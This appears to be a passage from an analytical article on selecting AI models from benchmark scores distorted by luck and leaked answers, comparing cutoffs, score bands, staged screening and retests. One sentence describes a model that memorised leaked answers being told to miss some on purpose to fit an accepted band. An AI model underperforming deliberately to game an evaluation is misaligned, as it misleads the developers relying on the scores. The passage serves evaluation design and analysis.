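In the field with the leak, the scores have a mean of 44.0 and a standard deviation of 11.5. Suppose a developer assumes that capability and error are both normally distributed and that luck has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. By the subtraction method, about 95% of the variance in scores is real, so a score of 95 implies an expected true rate of 93%. The correct figure is 43%. The leaked scores widen the spread, and the method counts that extra spread as real differences in capability, so it barely shrinks the least reliable scores.

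More candidates would not fix this, because a statistical model that assumes normal errors of equal variance can never produce a score reversal. The developer has to include the possibility of large faults from the start. But the scores alone can't show how common these faults are, since twenty scores of 95 look the same whether they come from leaked answers or excellent models. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as audits of the logs or tests with new questions.

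The method that worked best at Meta could do badly here. It lets the amount of shrinkage vary, which in effect means assuming that true effects have a heavy-tailed distribution, so it shrinks extreme results less. That is sensible if extreme results are usually real, but on a benchmark with leaks it would give more weight to scores inflated by the leaks.

A posterior can also strongly favor one model under the test conditions when a different model would be better in actual use. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods for estimating a neural network's uncertainty, using a hierarchical model that allowed some methods to have noisier results than others. On one dataset, the probability that Monte Carlo Dropout was better than Deep Ensembles was 1.000 with 50 training examples and 0.019 with 200. Both figures may be right,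 because the better method can change with the amount of data. Someone who chose between the two from the results with 50 examples and then used that method with 200 would probably have chosen the worse one.

As a precaution, the developer can repeat the calculation under several plausible priors and error models. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) does this with a family of priors and reports the widest range of results they allow. If the same candidate wins under every reasonable assumption, the developer needs no further analysis. If the winner depends on whether one score in 50 or one in 5,000 is faulty, more modelling is unlikely to settle the choice.

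### When a single cutoff is the best rule

A developer can use a cutoff without computing posterior means. Lagziel and Lehrer's Theorem 2 gives the condition under which this simpler rule is optimal. In their setting, the developer accepts or rejects each score, receiving a payoff u(V) for each accepted candidate and nothing for the rest. Let A and B be any two sets of possible scores such that every score in A is higher than every score in B. A cutoff is optimal for every increasing u if and only if, for all such pairs, the candidates scoring in A first-order stochastically dominate those scoring in B.

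If dominance holds, candidates with higher scores have at least as high an expected payoff under every increasing payoff function, so whenever a score is worth accepting, all higher scores are too. If dominance fails for some higher-scoring set A and lower-scoring set B, then under some increasing payoff function the candidates in B are worth more on average than those in A. Subtracting a suitable constant, such as the cost of deploying a model, makes A's expected payoff negative and leaves B's positive, so the best rule accepts the lower scores and rejects the higher ones.

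For risk-averse developers, whose payoff functions are increasing and concave, the theorem requires only second-order stochastic dominance, which means that every such developer would weakly prefer the candidates in A.

The monotone likelihood ratio property guarantees the dominance that the theorem requires, so a cutoff is safe when luck in the questions is the only error. Even without that dominance, a cutoff can be optimal for a particular payoff. If every candidate is worth having, for example, the best rule accepts them all. If a developer's payoff is capability minus a fixed cost c, a cutoff is optimal when the posterior mean crosses c only once, from below, as the score rises. In the field with the leak and a cost of 60, the posterior mean crosses twice, so the best rule accepts scores of 70 and rejects scores of 40 and 95.

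### Two score bands instead of one cutoff

Lagziel and Lehrer give an example in which no cutoff is optimal. Capability is spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, the error is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, and the payoff equals capability. A score S above zero can only come from a positive error, so capability is S − 0.5. Likewise, capability is S + 0.5 when the score is below zero, because the error must be negative.

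Capability is therefore positive when the score lies between −0.5 and 0, or between 0.5 and 1. A rule that accepts these two bands selects every candidate with positive capability and no others. Its payoff per candidate in the pool is

E[V · 1{accepted}] = ∫ v dv, for v from 0 to ½, which equals 1/8

where 1{accepted} is 1 for an accepted candidate and 0 for a rejected one. The best any single cutoff can do is 1/16, at a cutoff of either −0.5 or 0.5. A cutoff of zero accepts half the pool, as the two bands do, but its payoff is zero because the accepted candidates are no better than average. The two bands also accept as many unlucky candidates as lucky ones, so the accepted scores do not overstate capability on average.

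This comparison is based on total payoff. If the developer cares only about the average capability of the accepted models, a cutoff of 0.9 does better than the two bands, averaging 0.45 compared with 0.25, but it accepts only 5% of the pool.

In the earlier journal example, an editor who accepts papers graded A− or A+ but rejects those graded A publishes 9% of submissions, with an average quality of 10. An editor who accepts every paper graded A− or higher publishes 13%, with an average quality of 9.7. In the leaked benchmark example, a developer could accept scores from 70 to 90 and reject anything higher, which would select the 98 strong candidates that had not seen the answers.

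### Reasons to keep a cutoff

Lagziel and Lehrer note that cutoffs are simple, easy to apply and transparent, which makes them harder to manipulate. If a leaderboard accepted scores of 70 but rejected scores of 95, someone whose model had memorised the answers could instruct it to get enough of them wrong to score 70. Under a cutoff, no one gains by scoring lower. Resistance to manipulation matters less when a developer compares its own checkpoints, because no outsider is trying to pass.

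Rules with several bands are also easy to get wrong. In a second example, Lagziel and Lehrer change the errors to ±1/3 and give the optimal bands as 0 to 1/6 and 1/3 to 5/6. They miss a third band, from −1/3 to −1/6. Only candidates with negative errors can score there, so their capabilities must lie between 0 and 1/6, which makes them worth accepting too.

The bands also depend heavily on the size of the errors. Suppose the developer uses the two bands designed for errors of ±0.5, but the errors are actually ±0.25. The accepted candidates then have an average capability of zero, no better than a random draw. The best possible rule would be a cutoff of zero, with a payoff of about 0.094 per candidate. A developer who is unsure of the error model may therefore do better with a cutoff, even when a more complicated rule would be best in theory.

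A practical compromise is to keep the cutoff but retest any candidate whose score is surprisingly high. This avoids rewarding low scores, and the retest can provide evidence that a breakthrough is real.

### When more noise helps

A developer can also try to make the test more accurate. Lu and Smits showed that when a fixed share of candidates is selected, shrinking every error by the same factor never lowers the average capability of those selected. In their proof, smaller errors make selection more likely for candidates above a certain level of capability and less likely for those below it.

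With a fixed pass mark, larger errors in the scores can raise the average capability of the candidates who pass. If the errors are independent and normal, this can happen only when more than about 80% of candidates would pass without noise. For example, suppose a pool has a mean capability of 50, a standard deviation of 10 and a pass mark of 33.6. Without noise, 95% of candidates pass and their average capability is 51.1. With an error standard deviation of 16.8, 80% pass and their average is 51.8, the highest that added noise can produce in this pool.

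The higher average does not mean the selection has improved. Lu and Smits measure the loss from each wrong decision as the distance between the candidate's capability and the pass mark. By this measure, the noise in the example causes a loss of 2.1 points per candidate in the pool, mostly because good candidates fail. This loss never shrinks as the errors grow, even when the average rises.

The 80% figure assumes that errors are independent of capability. If errors tend to favour capable candidates, a little noise can raise the average at a pass mark that just over half would reach without noise. If errors tend to favour weak candidates, a little noise can raise the average even at pass marks that fewer than half would reach without it, because such errors pull the scores closer together and fewer candidates reach a high pass mark.

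Extra noise can help even when the number of places is fixed, if it changes the shape of the errors. Lagziel and Lehrer (2022), in *Screening Dominance*, call this a lucky coin toss. They prove that for every bounded pool and every share of places, some error distribution makes the selected group worse than it would be if the developer also added a random plus or minus to each score. Their working paper illustrates this with a faulty grading system:

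| True quality | Share of papers | Grade given |
|---|---|---|
| A (11) | 18% | A |
| B+ (9) | 32% | A− |
| A− (10) | 32% | B+ |
| B (8) | 18% | B |

An editor who takes the top half by grade gets all the A papers and all the B+ papers, with an average quality of 9.72. Suppose a coin toss moves each grade up or down by one step. The top half then contains all the A papers, half the B+ papers and half the A− papers. The average rises to 10.04 because the coin toss partly undoes the swap between A− and B+.

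An editor who knew about the swap could accept the papers graded A and B+ and get an average of 10.36. Lagziel and Lehrer prove that adding independent noise never helps someone who selects by posterior mean. Such a person could always add such noise themselves, so the noisier scores offer no new options. A developer who finds that random noise improves a selection should therefore suspect that the original ranking is wrong.

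They also give a condition for one test to be at least as good as another for every pool and every share of places when the developer uses cutoffs. For smoothly distributed errors, the gap between any two percentiles must be no wider for the better test's errors than for the other's. Multiplying all errors by a factor below 1 meets this condition, but adding the result of a coin toss to them does not.

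### Screening in stages

Developers often use a quick test to choose a shortlist and a better one to choose from it, as Microsoft did with its 19 cases and larger benchmarks. *Dynamic screening* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2022) shows that adding a stage can make the result worse. In its example, capability is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 5% of candidates can be chosen. The first test has errors spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25. The second is more accurate, with errors between −0.2 and 0.2.

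Taking the top 5% on the first test gives an average capability of about 0.925. Taking the top 10% on the first test and then the better half of those on the second gives about 0.922. The two-stage rule does slightly worse because its first stage admits weaker candidates, and some of them pass the second test by luck. The loss is tiny here, but any loss is surprising because the second test is more accurate.

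The loss occurs because the second stage doesn't use the first score. Every candidate in the top 5% on the first test is also in the top 10%, so a developer who kept both scores could still choose that top 5%. Choosing by the posterior mean given both scores therefore can't do worse on average than using the first test alone.

Lagziel and Lehrer compare one-stage selection with two-stage selection in which both stages use the same cutoff and equally noisy tests. They prove that, when capability and errors are bounded, one stage beats two if the share of candidates selected is small enough, and two stages win if it is large enough. With many stages that each remove only a few candidates, the selection approaches that of a perfect test. All these results require errors to be independent across stages.

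### Retesting on fresh questions

A retest helps most when the errors on the new questions are independent of those on the old ones. In the field with the 2% leak, 118 candidates reach a cutoff of 70. Of these, 100 are strong, with a true rate of 70%, and 18 are weak, with a true rate of 40%, so the average true rate of the group is 65.4%.

Suppose the developer retests these 118 on fresh questions, and that a new leak reaches 2% of them, independently of the first. All 100 strong candidates score at least 70 again. Of the 18 weak ones, an average of only 0.36 do. Dividing the expected totals gives an average true rate of about

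(100 × 70 + 0.36 × 40) / 100.36 = 69.9%

The table compares this with other ways of using a retest.

| Rule after the first cutoff of 70 | Expected number passing | Average true rate |
|---|---|---|
| No retest | 118 | 65.4% |
| Cutoff of 70 on the same questions | 118 | 65.4% |
| Cutoff of 70 on fresh questions, half the leaked candidates affected again | 109 | 67.5% |
| Cutoff of 70 on fresh questions, independent leak | 100.4 | 69.9% |
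| Cutoff of 90 on fresh questions, independent leak | 2.4 | 65.4% |

Reusing the leaked questions doesn't help because the leak lets the 18 weak candidates score 95 every time, so the same 118 candidates remain after any number of repeats. New questions help only partly if they leaked to many of the same models (third row). Too strict a cutoff on the retest cancels its benefit, since only candidates with the new leak can reach 90 (last row).

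How to combine the two scores depends on the likely source of error. If it is only luck, the developer should average them, giving more weight to the longer test. If the old questions may have leaked, the score on fresh questions should count for much more. In a simple average, a weak candidate that scored 95 on the old questions and 40 on the fresh ones would get 67.5, almost as much as a strong candidate that scored 70 on both.

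Reusing selection questions can be safe when checking whether an update improves the chosen model. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, point out that the update has to beat a score that luck has probably inflated, so the main risk is rejecting good updates rather than accepting bad ones. Reuse also requires fewer new evaluations because the chosen model's answers are already on file. With 256 new evaluations, a developer can compare the two models on 256 old questions but only 128 fresh ones.

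Chen and Li's statistical test combines old and fresh questions to decide whether to accept an update to the chosen model. They prove that if an update is no better than that model, the test accepts it at most 5% of the time. The proof assumes that the questions are independent draws, that the developer fixed the plan for the update before seeing the selection scores, and that the update's training data is independent of the selection questions. If the answers to those questions leaked into the training data, the update could pass by memorising them. On a mixture of helpful and harmful updates, using the test raised accuracy by 1.9 points on a word-inflection task and 16.8 points on sorting bank customers' messages, compared with accepting every update. Compared with accepting none, the gains were 4.5 and 5.4 points. The test was not clearly more accurate than one of the same cost that used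 only fresh questions.
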